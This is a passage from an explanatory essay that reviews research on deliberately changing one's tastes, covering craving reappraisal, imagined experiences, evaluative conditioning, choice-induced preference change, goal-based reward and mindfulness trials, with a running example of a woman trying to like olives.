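More practice might help. Rangel, who ran the laboratory where Hutcherson worked, had previously found that dieters who made healthy choices seemed to rely on the ventromedial area alone. In Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice*, the researchers speculate that dieters are so used to self-control that their brains no longer show a struggle. Alternatively, people who struggle less may be more likely to stay on a diet. *Self-regulation training generalizability using the regulation of craving task* (2024) tested whether practice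 at delaying cigarettes carried over to food. The smokers who practised showed more prefrontal activity over time when they tried to control food cravings, but the study found no evidence that the amount of practice mattered.

### Telling the experimenter what they want to hear

A smoker who has just followed an instruction to think about lung cancer can easily guess which rating the experimenter hopes to see. In the experiment by Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues, the experimenter first went through a list of medical complications with each smoker, adding any the smoker had missed. Some of the reported fall in craving could therefore be due to politeness or a wish to seem good at the task.

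Giuliani and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that nobody expected them to succeed every time and that honest ratings were important. Other researchers gave the answers real consequences. In the 2012 experiment, which Rangel discussed in an interview with Munoz of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, participants had fasted for four hours and placed real bids, so a hungry person who bid too little out of politeness might go without a snack. In Wilson's experiment, participants knew that their answer would determine whether they ate or missed out on one of the foods.

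These incentives are weak. Each answer in Wilson's scanner task had a 1 in 270 chance of counting, so a participant could politely refuse every cookie at little risk. The liking ratings before and after the task, which are the evidence for a lingering change, had no consequences for participants. Wilson and colleagues asked people to rate their liking "right now" partly to discourage them from repeating their earlier answers.

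Even so, compliance is a poor explanation for the lingering effect of the health instruction. To fake that effect, participants would have had to remember which of the 135 foods they had seen under that instruction and raise their ratings of the healthier ones. Someone who just wanted to look health-conscious would have raised the ratings of healthy foods from all three sets. Compliance could more easily explain the large changes during the task, when the instruction was fresh in participants' minds.

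Brain scans are a partial check on whether smokers report their cravings honestly. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues found that craving ratings rose and fell with activity in the ventral striatum from one picture to the next, which would be surprising if smokers were inventing their ratings. But someone who follows instructions to picture a diseased lung will have different brain activity from someone who pictures a relaxing smoke, whether or not the cigarette has become less appealing.

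Another approach is to measure something that people can't easily control. Lev-Ari, Kreiner and Avni (2022), in *Food Attentional Bias and Eating Disordered symptomology*, randomly assigned 95 people to recite one of three sets of five sentences. One set played down the rewards of high-calorie food, another played them up, and the third was about the person's day. A computer task measured how strongly pictures of food drew their attention before and after reciting. Afterwards, food drew the least attention from the people who had played down its rewards. Few participants could have worked out how to fake this result, but a change in attention is weak evidence that the food would have tasted any different.

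### Foods people dislike

Most of this research is about resisting tempting food, and far fewer experiments have tried to make people enjoy food they dislike. Giuliani and colleagues asked participants to reappraise only foods they craved. Wilson and colleagues recruited only people who often ate the kinds of food shown in the study's pictures. Those choices suit research on dieting, but they leave Ruth's problem largely unstudied.

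Boswell and colleagues came closer when they increased people's craving for healthy foods, but many healthy foods are pleasant to eat. Someone who already enjoys strawberries can want them more by thinking about their benefits, as Tooming's account of imagination would predict. It would take a separate experiment to show that the same strategy works when people think about a food whose taste they dislike.

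Success at resisting temptation also doesn't imply that people could learn to enjoy what they dislike. A smoker can want a cigarette less by thinking about cancer, even if it would taste as good as ever, and olives could come to appeal to Ruth without tasting any better. To test whether the taste itself can change, an experiment would have to feed a disliked food to people who are trying to like it, and later compare them with people who had simply eaten it.

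Maier and Hare did include food that people found unpleasant. Their participants first rated 180 foods for taste and healthiness, then decided which ones they would be willing to eat. About three-quarters of these decisions involved food that was either tasty but unhealthy or healthy but unpleasant. The experimenters encouraged participants to make the healthier choice as often as possible, and warned them that they would have to eat one of the foods they accepted. People with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and striatum while reappraising emotional photographs also made more of the healthy choices. But participants rated the foods' taste before making these choices, and the aim was to overrule their tastes, so the study doesn't show whether they came to like the unpleasant foods more.

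## Experiments on imagining, pairing and choosing

In the craving experiments, people tried to change how they felt about a food by thinking hard about it, and most of the change had gone within an hour. But people also grow fond of places where they have been happy, and of things they happened to pick, without trying to. If Ruth could start these kinds of learning on purpose, she might not have to talk herself out of disliking olives.

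Experimenters have tried to produce such likings by having people imagine pleasant events, see one thing alongside another, make choices and take on goals. Nearly all of these experiments began with things the participants neither liked nor disliked, which is an easier starting point than Ruth's.

### Imagining a pleasant event

Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019), in *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, asked participants to name 100 places and 150 people they knew, and to rate how much they liked each one on a nine-point scale. The researchers then picked 28 places that each participant felt neutral about. They paired half of these with the people the participant liked most, and half with people the participant disliked. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw each pair three times, for seven and a half seconds each time, while trying to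 imagine meeting that person at that place as vividly as they could.

Afterwards, participants liked the places more than before, and their liking had increased more for places where they had imagined meeting someone they liked than for the others. Among the 18 participants with usable scans, this difference was 0.87 times its standard deviation. Benoit and colleagues preregistered a second experiment with 30 new participants, in which the difference was 0.69 times its standard deviation. Participants had spent less than half a minute imagining each meeting.

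Participants also liked places more after imagining meeting people they disliked there. Thinking of a place several times may make it more appealing, as repeated exposure often does. The experiment had no comparison, such as places imagined with neutral people, so it can't show how large that effect was. But exposure doesn't explain why imagining liked people produced the larger gain, because participants imagined both kinds of meeting equally often.

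Brain scans showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that usually tracks value, while participants imagined the meetings predicted how much they would later warm to the place. Benoit and colleagues proposed that this activity reflected a prediction error. On their account, an imagined meeting with a friend at the post office feels better than the post office normally does, so the brain raises its estimate of the post office's value.

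Benoit's group tested that proposal in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*. Each of the 49 participants named six acquaintances they felt neutral about. In each of 96 rounds, they chose between two of them and spent eight seconds imagining the chosen one in a scene supplied by the experimenters, such as wishing the participant a happy birthday or returning a borrowed bike broken. The scenes were pleasant 80% of the time for two of the acquaintances and 30% of the time for two others. The last two never appeared. Participants increasingly chose the acquaintances whose scenes were usually pleasant, and their liking for them rose relative to the two they never imagined. Their liking for the acquaintances whose scenes were mostly dull or unpleasant did not reliably change.

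The learning rule behind Ruth's numbers explained these choices better than any of its rivals for 32 of the 49 participants. One rival explanation was that people just repeat earlier choices. Under the learning rule, each acquaintance started with a learned value of 0.5, and an imagined scene counted as a reward of 1 if the participant found it pleasant and 0 if not. With an invented learning rate of 0.2, one pleasant scene raises the value to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.68. Activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with the prediction errors, as it does when people receive real rewards.

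This is good evidence that a thought can change a learned value when nothing new has happened in the world. In Byrnes's model, something has to override the predictor's guess before the predictor can learn, and the pleasure of an imagined scene seems to have been enough. Ruth wouldn't have to surprise herself, because under this rule a scene produces a prediction error whenever it feels better than the current value of the thing in it, even if she wrote the scene and knows how it ends. The participants in the 2019 experiment were given only a name and a place, and invented the meetings themselves.

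Ruth could follow the same instructions at home by picturing her favourite people around a bowl of olives. In *Simulation-based learning influences real-life attitudes*, Paulus, Dabas and colleagues (2022) found that imagining a familiar person at a familiar place strengthens the existing association between them and transfers some of the feeling about the person to the place. Olives might therefore remind Ruth of those people more readily, and some of her affection for them might transfer to the olives. The method may work less well for people high in neuroticism, since there is preliminary evidence that they learn less from pleasant events they imagine.

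Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 experiment shows how long such a change lasts. Participants also rated places and people by name only. The experiments changed how pleasant it was to think about a place or person, but did not test whether participants enjoyed the real thing more, such as actually being at the post office.

Imagery can also strengthen a craving. In *Imaginary Relish and Exquisite Torture* (2005), the psychologists David Kavanagh, Jackie Andrade and Jon May set out the elaborated intrusion theory of desire. According to the theory, a craving often starts when a cue or a pang of hunger brings a food or drug to mind, though the thought seems spontaneous. If the thought is pleasant, the person goes on to picture the food and imagine its smell and taste. She enjoys this at first, but it also makes her more aware that she doesn't have the food, so she keeps thinking about it. Vivid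 imagery uses limited mental capacity, so the theory implies that another task requiring mental pictures could weaken the craving.

A smoker might use this to crave less, but it is harder to see how Ruth could use it to crave olives more. The cycle requires imagining a pleasant taste, and Tooming's account implies that Ruth can imagine only the olives she knows. If she imagines their bitterness in more detail, she will probably want them less.

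### Seeing one thing alongside another

The imagined meetings copy a simpler procedure called evaluative conditioning. People who see a neutral thing together with something pleasant come to like the neutral thing more, and those who see it with something unpleasant come to like it less. For instance, a stranger who keeps appearing next to a cute dog may come to seem nicer.

How often the two things occur together seems to matter most. The Belgian psychologist Frank Baeyens and colleagues found in the 1990s that how well one predicts the other makes little difference. Evaluative conditioning also seems not to be subject to blocking, so if Ruth's liking can change in this way, she could come to like olives more even when they are paired with dinners she was sure she would enjoy.

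When people have come to like something by seeing it paired with a pleasant thing, their liking for it tends to fall if experimenters later make the pleasant thing less pleasant. For example, if Ruth came to like olives by eating them to her favourite record for a month, she could go off them after growing sick of the record.

Psychologists have also tested how much control people have over the influence of pairings. In *Dissociating Controllable and Uncontrollable Effects of Affective Stimuli on Attitudes and Consumption*, Hütter and Sweldens (2018) showed participants things paired with something pleasant or unpleasant. Beforehand, they asked some participants to let the pairings influence their impressions in the usual direction, and others to reverse the influence, so that a thing shown with something pleasant should count as bad. The second group did form reversed impressions, but the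 effect was smaller than in the first group.

The difference in size matters because it shows how much of the influence people can't control. Let C be the part they can control and U the part they can't. The total shift is C + U in the group that follows the usual direction and −C + U in the group that reverses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pairings shift impressions by +2.0 in the first group and −1.2 in the second. Then C is 1.6 and U is 0.4. If people had complete control, U would be zero and the second group would have reached −2.0.

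However, the calculation assumes that reversing an influence is as easy as following it. Reversing takes an extra mental step, and participants who sometimes forgot that step would also fall short of −2.0, even if they could control the whole influence. Gawronski, Balas and Creighton (2014), in *Can the Formation of Conditioned Attitudes Be Intentionally Controlled?*, had likewise found that people could reduce the influence of such pairings by trying, but couldn't get rid of it.

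Both experiments were mainly about resisting an influence, whereas Ruth wants to be influenced. The participants whom Hütter and Sweldens asked to follow the usual direction are closer to her situation, but their results are weak evidence that people can create a liking on purpose, because the instructions told them which impressions to form. The results from the group asked to reverse that direction are more informative. If the pairings still partly influenced people who were aiming for the opposite, pairing might work on Ruth even if she doubts it will.

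That also means Ruth can't choose which pairings will change what she likes. Sunscreen advertisements that show skin cancer may make people feel worse about sunscreen, even if they understand that it prevents cancer. Ruth may like olives less after eating them during a family argument, even though she knows they didn't cause it.

### Choosing between similar things

People often value a thing more after they have chosen it. The psychologist Jack Brehm published the classic experiment in 1956, and later researchers have mostly followed its design. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having thoughts that conflict. Someone who has turned down an art print is uncomfortable thinking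 about how attractive it was, so she comes to think less of it.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen argued in 2010 that the design would give this result even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that ratings and choices both partly reflect what people prefer, and that ratings are not perfectly accurate. A choice is then further evidence of what the person already preferred.

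Suppose 100 people rate print A one point above print B, and their preferences never change. Later, 70 of them choose A and 30 choose B. Those who choose A probably preferred it by more than their first rating showed, and those who choose B probably preferred A by less, or not at all. When they rate the prints again, the average gap across all 100 is still one point, but it might be 1.3 points among the 70 and 0.3 among the 30. (These numbers are invented, but they average correctly, since 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1.)

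Researchers using the classic design measure how far the chosen print has risen relative to the rejected one. For the 70 people who chose the print they had first placed one point ahead, its lead has grown from 1 to 1.3, a gain of 0.3. The other 30 chose the print they had first placed one point behind, and it is now only 0.3 behind, a gain of 0.7. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 points. People's preferences did not change. The gain, which looks like an effect of choosing, appears because the choices gave the researcher more information about those preferences.

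Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The children first chose between two of three stickers that they had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and the third. They picked the rejected one 37% of the time, and the experimenters took anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting it had made the children like it less. But suppose each child had slightly preferred some stickers to others all along. A child who picks sticker A over B must rank the three ABC, ACB or CAB. C ranks above B in two of these three orders, so children should pick B only about a third of the time even if their preferences never changed.

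Chen and Risen also presented their general argument as a mathematical theorem. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be rescued. It assumes that the average gap between A and B stays the same from the first rating to the second. This need not hold, because people whose first rating happened to put A too far ahead should, on average, show a smaller gap the second time. Alós-Ferrer and Shi add that the effect has also appeared in "blind" choices, where people pick without knowing which option is which, so their picks can't reveal a preference.

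Chen and Risen also tested the criticism of the design directly, so it doesn't depend on the theorem. Participants ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half made this choice between the two rankings, as in the classic design. The other half made it after both rankings, so it couldn't have affected either. The table shows how many places the chosen print gained on the rejected one between the two rankings.

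| Experiment | Choice made between the rankings | Choice made after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people, with only a small chance of receiving the chosen print | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| 100 people, who expected to receive the chosen print | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, most of the apparent effect was there before anyone had chosen, and the two groups did not differ reliably. In the second, about half was there beforehand, and the remaining difference of one place fell just short of statistical significance. Choosing may therefore have had some effect when people expected to take the print home, but the classic design would have made it look twice as large.

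Researchers then redesigned their experiments to correct for this problem and still found the effect. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that journals' preference for positive results could explain it. When two groups differ by that much, the average member of the higher group scores above about two-thirds of the lower group.

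The effect may need very little reasoning. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* describes seven experiments with a total of 189 infants too young to talk, who liked something less after not choosing it. Some researchers think adults' preferences change while they are deciding, because comparing two similar options draws their attention to good points they had overlooked. This would be more useful to Ruth than dissonance, because she can look for good points whenever she likes.

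A choice might also have a lasting effect. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, people who had chosen between similar holiday destinations rated their choices as more desirable straight afterwards and again three years later. Their ratings did not change in this way when a computer had told them what to choose. That comparison doesn't answer Chen and Risen by itself, because a computer's choice gives no information about a person's taste. Under their argument, we would also expect only people's own choices to go with higher ratings, both straight afterwards and three years later.

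If the choice does have to be her own, Ruth may find it hard to use choosing as a technique. She could make herself take olives instead of cheese every evening, but she would know it was an exercise. According to the dissonance explanation, people adjust their feelings to fit a decision that would otherwise seem odd to them. Ruth's decision wouldn't seem odd to her, because she has a good reason for it that has nothing to do with the taste. Experiments on persuasion also suggest that free choice matters. In one that Chen and Risen cite, people who freely agreed to write an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position more than people who had to write it.

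### Making something a goal

Juechems and Summerfield's theory that reward is progress towards a goal implies that a person could make almost anything rewarding by aiming for it. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, tested this with abstract images. They told participants, who had never seen the images before, which one counted as success, and the participants then learned which actions would produce it. The images produced reliable reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine, much as winning points did. These signals were more reliable in people whose prefrontal cortex was more active while they took in the goal.

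In Molinaro and Collins (2026), *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, students learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a point. In others, it brought up an abstract image that the screen had just labelled as the goal. The 54 students in the first experiment learned less well from images than from points, even when the goal image stayed the same throughout the round. Their learning got worse as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. Later experiments examined why images worked less well than points.

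Molinaro and Collins think this happens because people have to hold a new goal in working memory, the small amount of information they can keep in mind at once, which leaves less room for learning. Once a goal can be reduced to a simple rule, long-term memory can take over. In their second experiment, 51 students learned better when a single feature, such as being filled in, marked out the goal images than when they had to remember particular combinations of shape, colour and filling. If this also applies to eating, "eat one olive every evening" would be a better goal for Ruth than a plan that depends on the type of olive, the company and the day of the week.

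There is also some evidence that people come to prefer the goal itself. When the same images served as goals throughout an experiment, students started out neutral towards them but preferred them more strongly over time. This bears on a disagreement between Byrnes's theory and the goal theory about people who adopt a goal for no particular reason. The students had no reason to care about a coloured pattern, yet it came to work as a reward. Byrnes could reply that they already liked the thought of doing well, and that this made the pattern appealing.

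In all these experiments, someone else set the goal. Molinaro and Collins say that goals people set for themselves still need testing, and they mention that people often make New Year's resolutions but seldom complete them. The preference for the images might also have faded after the task, when the images no longer meant success.

### Starting from dislike

The goal experiment closest to Ruth's situation is a game in which people tried to score nothing. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins gave 90 people a similar task with pictures and keys. In half the rounds the goal was to get "+1", as usual, and in the other half it was "+0". Participants chose the correct key 83% of the time when aiming for +1 and 77% when aiming for +0, where guessing would have given 33%. The gap narrowed with practice. People can evidently work towards an outcome they would normally regard as a failure.

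Participants could have succeeded without finding zero rewarding, by remembering that "+0" meant "correct". The model that best fitted their answers combined working memory with a habit-like process, which strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture regardless of the result. It did better than a model that included learning from reward. A zero on a screen is also at worst a little disappointing, whereas Ruth's goal would require her to put something in her mouth that she finds nasty.

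Researchers who study evaluative conditioning have worked with real dislikes, but usually ones they had just created. They show people a neutral thing with something unpleasant until people dislike the neutral thing, then show it with something pleasant. Kerkhof and colleagues reported in 2011 that this second step, called counterconditioning, effectively changes the new preference. Encouragingly, a dislike doesn't prevent further learning. But a dislike that people formed from pictures a few minutes earlier may be much easier to change than Ruth's, which she has had since childhood and which is renewed each time she eats a plain olive.

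The experiments on imagining have not tried to improve anything that people dislike. Benoit and colleagues used disliked people, but only to see how they would affect places chosen because participants felt neutral about them. They could test Ruth's case by keeping the liked people and replacing the neutral places with ones that participants strongly dislike. The learning rule predicts larger prediction errors in that test, because a pleasant meeting would exceed a low expectation by more. This prediction holds only if participants can still enjoy imagining the meeting in a place they strongly dislike.

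Chen and Risen's prints didn't test dislike either, because they ranked seventh and ninth out of fifteen, in the middle of the range. Ruth could set up a fairer test by choosing between olives and something she dislikes equally, such as anchovies. She could then make a real choice, without forcing herself to pick olives over cheese. If the corrected studies apply to disliked foods, the food she picked should become slightly less unpleasant to think about, though she might pick the anchovies.

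Dissonance researchers have also studied people who put up with something unpleasant to get something they want. Chen and Risen describe experiments from 1959 and 1966 in which people who went through a severe initiation to join a group liked the group more than people who had a mild one. Everyone agreed to the initiation, so the flaw in the classic choice design doesn't affect this result. But people came to like the group more, and the finding gives no reason to think that they enjoyed the initiation. If Ruth eats olives she can't stand to belong to the family, she may grow fonder of her in-laws without disliking the olives any less.

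## Training studies with mindfulness and brain feedback

The experiments on imagining and pairing combined something pleasant with the thing people were meant to like. Mindfulness training would instead have Ruth pay closer attention to the olive itself. In brain feedback, people watch a reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it, which can be done without the olive. Many of these studies gave people days or weeks of practice, so they can show what people can do after training as well as what a beginner can do in an hour.

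### Observing an urge without acting on it

Psychologists usually define mindfulness as paying attention to present experience with curiosity and without judging it. The American psychiatrist Judson Brewer has applied it to smoking and overeating. In *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation*, Brewer, Mallik and colleagues (2011) describe a four-week course that taught smokers to recognise a craving, accept it, investigate it and note how it felt in the body. The smokers also meditated on the breath and practised paying attention while walking and while smoking.

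A smoker who follows these instructions doesn't try to weaken her craving, as she would in reappraisal by thinking about lung cancer. Ruth would eat an olive in the same way, chewing slowly and noticing when the bitterness begins, where she feels it and whether it changes. If she felt an urge to spit the olive out, she would observe the urge too, without acting on it or trying to talk herself out of it.

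This avoids the problem that Elster raised about straining for enjoyment, unless Ruth keeps checking whether the practice has worked.

### Correcting an outdated value

Ludwig, Brown and Brewer (2020), in *Self-Regulation Without Force*, propose how paying attention could change what people find rewarding. Their example is a woman who learned as a child to associate cake with parties, friends and presents. Decades later, the learned value of cake is still high, and seeing a cake at work makes her want to eat it. She eats it without much thought and notices only its most obvious feature, the sweetness, which matches what she expected. If she paid attention, she would also notice the heaviness in her stomach, the tiredness and perhaps some guilt. The whole experience would then be less rewarding than she expected, and this prediction error would lower the learned value of cake.

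The person has to notice what eating is like while she is doing it or just afterwards. Thinking about the harm cake does is supposed to have much less effect. Ludwig and colleagues point out that many people know overeating is bad for them and carry on.

If the theory is right, attention makes a learned value more accurate, and the person can't choose whether that value rises or falls. For example, one participant in a mindful-eating programme, whose diary Ludwig and colleagues quote, tried a friend's frosted apple cake and compared it to a spoonful of sugar straight from the bag. Later she shared a caramel brownie with ice cream, ate it attentively and found it "amazing".

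For Ruth, the result depends on how olives taste when she pays attention. Suppose her learned value is still −4, but her in-laws' olives are milder than the ones she ate as a child and would yield −1 if she tasted them properly. (These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.) At present she swallows them fast and notices only the first second of bitterness, so she keeps getting −4. By the update rule, with the same learning rate of 0.2, five attentive tastings would raise the value to about −2. Further tastings would bring it closer to −1, but never make it positive. If she instead noticed more bitterness than ever before, her dislike would grow.

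The example assumes that attention reveals how the olive tastes without changing it. But attending to the saltiness may itself make someone enjoy it more. Attention would then have changed the reward, making it harder to say which value is accurate.

Ludwig and colleagues also accept the older explanation that mindfulness might help because observing an urge opens a gap between feeling it and acting on it. A smoker could use that gap to leave a cigarette in the packet even if she wanted it as much as ever. This would change only her choice, whereas updating would change the learned value behind it.

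When Ludwig and colleagues published the theory, they said that no one had yet directly tested whether mindfulness changes reward value. They cited an experience-sampling study in which people got less pleasure from giving in to desires that conflicted with their goals, mostly because of feelings such as guilt and regret. This suggests that such indulgences have an unpleasant side that people could notice by paying attention. Ludwig and colleagues also disclosed that Brewer owned stock in the company that developed the mindfulness app they discuss.

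### Quitting smoking

Brewer's smoking trial produced the approach's most impressive result. He and his colleagues randomly assigned 88 adults who smoked about 20 cigarettes a day to mindfulness training or to Freedom From Smoking, the American Lung Association's standard programme, which teaches smokers to identify their triggers, plan for them and relax. Both groups had eight 90-minute sessions over four weeks, with a quit date halfway through.

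By the end of treatment, 36% of the mindfulness group and 15% of the other group had not smoked for a week, according to their reports and breath tests. That difference could have been due to chance. Seventeen weeks after treatment began, the figures were 31% and 6%, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. In the mindfulness group, people who meditated more at home tended to smoke less by the end of treatment.

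However, the published odds ratio of 6.75 is based on small groups, with 9 of 29 people abstaining in the mindfulness group and 2 of 32 in the comparison group. The comparison group also did unusually badly. Brewer and colleagues note that about 11% of smokers who try to quit by themselves succeed. They suggest that the standard programme may have worked less well because they compressed it from eight weeks into four and did not encourage medication, although its instructors usually do.

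A later paper, also called *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation* (Elwafi, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2013), analyzed the 33 people who received the mindfulness training. Before treatment, craving and smoking had a correlation of 0.58, so differences in craving accounted for about a third of the differences in how much people smoked. By the end, the correlation was 0.13, and craving accounted for less than 2%. People who still craved cigarettes no longer smoked more than those who didn't, which fits the idea of a gap between urge and action better than the idea of a corrected value. Part of the drop in correlation may be statistical. When many people have nearly stopped smoking, they differ less in how much they smoke, which tends to shrink any correlation with craving.

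Later trials have not reproduced the large advantage. Davis, Manley and colleagues reported in 2014 on 175 smokers of low socioeconomic status. The comparison treatment was again based on Freedom From Smoking, but abstinence rates after six months did not differ significantly between the two treatments. *Effect of a mindfulness training app on a cigarette quit attempt* (2023) describes an earlier trial that compared a mindfulness app with one that only monitored smoking. Both groups cut down, and similar proportions quit.

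*Mindfulness for smoking cessation* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covered 21 trials with 8,186 participants. Some of the trials tested related treatments such as yoga and acceptance and commitment therapy. The review required at least six months of follow-up, which ruled out Brewer's 17-week result. The table shows that result alongside the app trial and the review's pooled estimates for mindfulness training.

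| Comparison | Follow-up | Abstinent with mindfulness | Abstinent in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues: standard programme | 17 weeks | 31% | 6% |
| App trial: monitoring only | 6 months | 10% | 12% |
| Jackson and colleagues: equally intensive treatment, 3 trials | 6 months or more | 16% | 16% |
| Jackson and colleagues: less intensive treatment, 5 trials | 6 months or more | 14% | 11% |
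| Jackson and colleagues: no treatment, 1 trial | 6 months or more | 10% | 12% |

The pooled estimates are imprecise. Compared with equally intensive treatment, mindfulness could have lowered quit rates by a third or raised them by nearly half. Jackson and colleagues therefore rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, and think future trials may change these estimates.

*Effectiveness of the Components of a Digital Multiple Health Behavior Change Intervention* (2026), one of the newest trials, is less encouraging. It tested a programme for people who had looked for help online, and randomised each component separately to estimate what mindfulness contributed. After two months, mindfulness had multiplied the odds of quitting by 0.35. If 20% of people would have quit without it, only about 8% would quit with it. The harm was less evident by four months. Digital mindfulness exercises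 may differ a good deal from eight sessions with an experienced teacher, so the result doesn't show that Brewer's course would also do harm.

These trials measured whether people stopped smoking, which is evidence about what they chose, so the quit rates don't show whether cigarettes had become less pleasant to smoke. Ludwig and colleagues report that smokers who paid attention to each moment of a cigarette noticed an unpleasant taste and smell they had previously overlooked, but they describe this as anecdotal.

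### Rating contentment after eating

Testing the updating theory more directly requires tracking the learned value itself. Taylor, Moseley and colleagues (2021) tried to do this in *Awareness drives changes in reward value which predict eating behavior change*, with a phone app that 64 women used for eight weeks. The app had short lessons in mindful eating and an exercise for moments of craving. In the exercise, the user imagined eating her usual amount of the craved food and noticed how her body felt. She then rated how her craving had changed and decided whether to eat. If she ate, she recorded how much, paid attention to her body, thoughts and emotions, and rated how content she felt.

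Taylor and colleagues applied the same kind of learning rule that describes Ruth's olives to the contentment ratings. The estimated learned value of eating fell by an average of 0.006 each time the women used the exercise, with ratings running from −1 to 1. The women also ate less often and in smaller amounts. These results come from the 33 women who had used the exercise at least ten times and whose data fitted the model.

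Among the 46 women who completed the final questionnaires, scores for stress eating fell from 40.4 to 30.6, and scores for food craving fell from 56.9 to 42.2. Both changes were large, at more than 1.2 standard deviations. But the study had no comparison group, and 18 of the 64 women had dropped out. Women who join a programme because their eating is going badly might improve without it, and after eight weeks of lessons about emotional eating they could guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

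A second study covered 1,119 people who used the app in ordinary life. The estimated value fell again, but eating did not. The 75 people who had used the exercise most showed no reliable change in how often they chose to eat, while the other 1,044, who had used it fewer than ten times, chose to eat slightly more often over successive uses. Taylor and colleagues suggest that people may first need to experience the consequences of eating several times before they cut back.

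The fall in estimated value is also weaker evidence than it appears. The learning rule moves the value towards whatever contentment people report, so a fall means they felt less content after eating than the model's starting estimate implied. Taylor and colleagues fitted the model partly to people's decisions about eating, so it is less surprising that the model's values predicted those decisions. Contentment after a meal also depends on fullness and guilt. Someone could come to feel less content after eating a whole cake but still enjoy each mouthful as much as before.

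In both studies, craving ratings did not change with practice. Taylor and colleagues interpret this to mean that wanting changes later than the learned value. But participants rated their craving relative to its strength a minute or so earlier, so the unchanged ratings show that the exercise had about the same immediate effect each time, not whether people arrived with weaker cravings. *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior* extended the approach to smokers, but it too had no comparison group.

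Studies with comparison groups have found smaller effects on the brain. *The effects of an 8-week mindful eating intervention on anticipatory reward responses* (2023) compared training in mindful eating with cooking classes. After the mindful eating training, people's midbrains responded slightly less to the prospect of food relative to money. The researchers found no effect in the striatum or on how fast people responded to earn the rewards.

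The evidence on binge eating looks stronger. Liu, Tynan and colleagues (2025), in *Mindfulness-based interventions for binge eating*, note that earlier reviews had found medium-to-large or large reductions in bingeing. But those are changes in what people do, and like the craving experiments they involve tempting food, whereas Ruth needs to discover that a nasty food is better than she remembers.

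### Weaker prediction errors in meditators

The updating theory depends on prediction errors, so it matters whether meditation changes them. Kirk and Montague (2015), in *Mindfulness meditation modulates reward prediction errors in a passive conditioning task*, scanned 28 people with an average of ten years' meditation experience and 30 non-meditators of similar age, education and income. A yellow light came on, and six seconds later a pump squirted fruit juice into the participant's mouth. After 45 repetitions, the juice sometimes came four seconds late. Participants were then surprised twice, first when the juice didn't arrive on time and again when it came late.

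In the people who didn't meditate, both surprises produced clear responses in the putamen, part of the striatum. The meditators showed no reliable response there to either. But when the groups were compared directly, they differed only on the left side, and only when Kirk and Montague limited the search to a region they had chosen in advance.

The meditators weren't indifferent to the juice. In the first round, before the timing became predictable, their putamen had responded as much as other people's, and participants said afterwards that they had enjoyed the taste. So the difference seems to lie in how the meditators' brains handled a surprise. During juice delivery they also had more activity in the posterior insula, which registers the state of the body. Kirk and Montague take this as a sign that the meditators were attending to bodily sensations.

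People who take up meditation may already differ from those who don't, and this study compared the two groups only once. But Kirk, Pagnoni and colleagues (2019), in *Short-term mindfulness practice attenuates reward prediction errors signals in the brain*, also reported weaker signals after a short period of practice, which suggests that pre-existing differences aren't the whole explanation.

Weaker prediction errors do not fit the updating theory well. If Ruth's brain registered only half of each error, her attentive tastings would raise the value of olives half as fast. But learning also depends on the learning rate, and some evidence suggests that meditation can help with learning. *Brief mindfulness-based meditation enhances the speed of learning following positive prediction errors* (2024) compared people who had just meditated with people who had done a puzzle. The meditators learned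 faster from outcomes that were better than expected. In *Greater mindful eating practice is associated with better reversal learning*, Janssen, Duif and colleagues (2018) found that, among 65 healthy people, those who had practised mindful eating more were better at learning when the rewarded choices changed. Other differences between them, such as diligence, may explain this result.

If meditators do learn faster from good surprises than from bad ones, attention would bias their learned values upward rather than simply make them more accurate. Suppose half of Ruth's olives yield −1 and half yield −5. With equal learning rates, the value she learns for olives would settle around the average, −3. With a rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, it would settle around −2. She would expect olives to be better than they are and might find it easier to take one, but no olive would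 taste any better.

### Joy without an outside cause

Some meditators report pleasure much stronger than a squirt of juice gives, in a series of states of deep absorption that Buddhists call jhana. In one common method, the meditator steadies her attention on the breath until a pleasant feeling appears somewhere in the body, then attends to that feeling until it fills her awareness. People describe intense joy in the early states, which gives way to contentment and calm in the later ones.

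Michael Hagerty and colleagues published the first brain recordings of these states in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (2013). Their single subject, a highly experienced meditator, reported extreme joy while activity rose in his nucleus accumbens. They considered and rejected three external ways he might have stimulated his reward system, and concluded that he had done it by mental activity alone.

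Winson Yang and colleagues later studied another skilled meditator in far more detail, in *Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity in deep absorptive meditation states*. They recorded 27 sessions with a powerful MRI scanner and asked the meditator to rate each experience immediately afterwards. The meditative states coincided with distinctive patterns of activity across many brain regions, and some of these patterns varied with the meditator's ratings.

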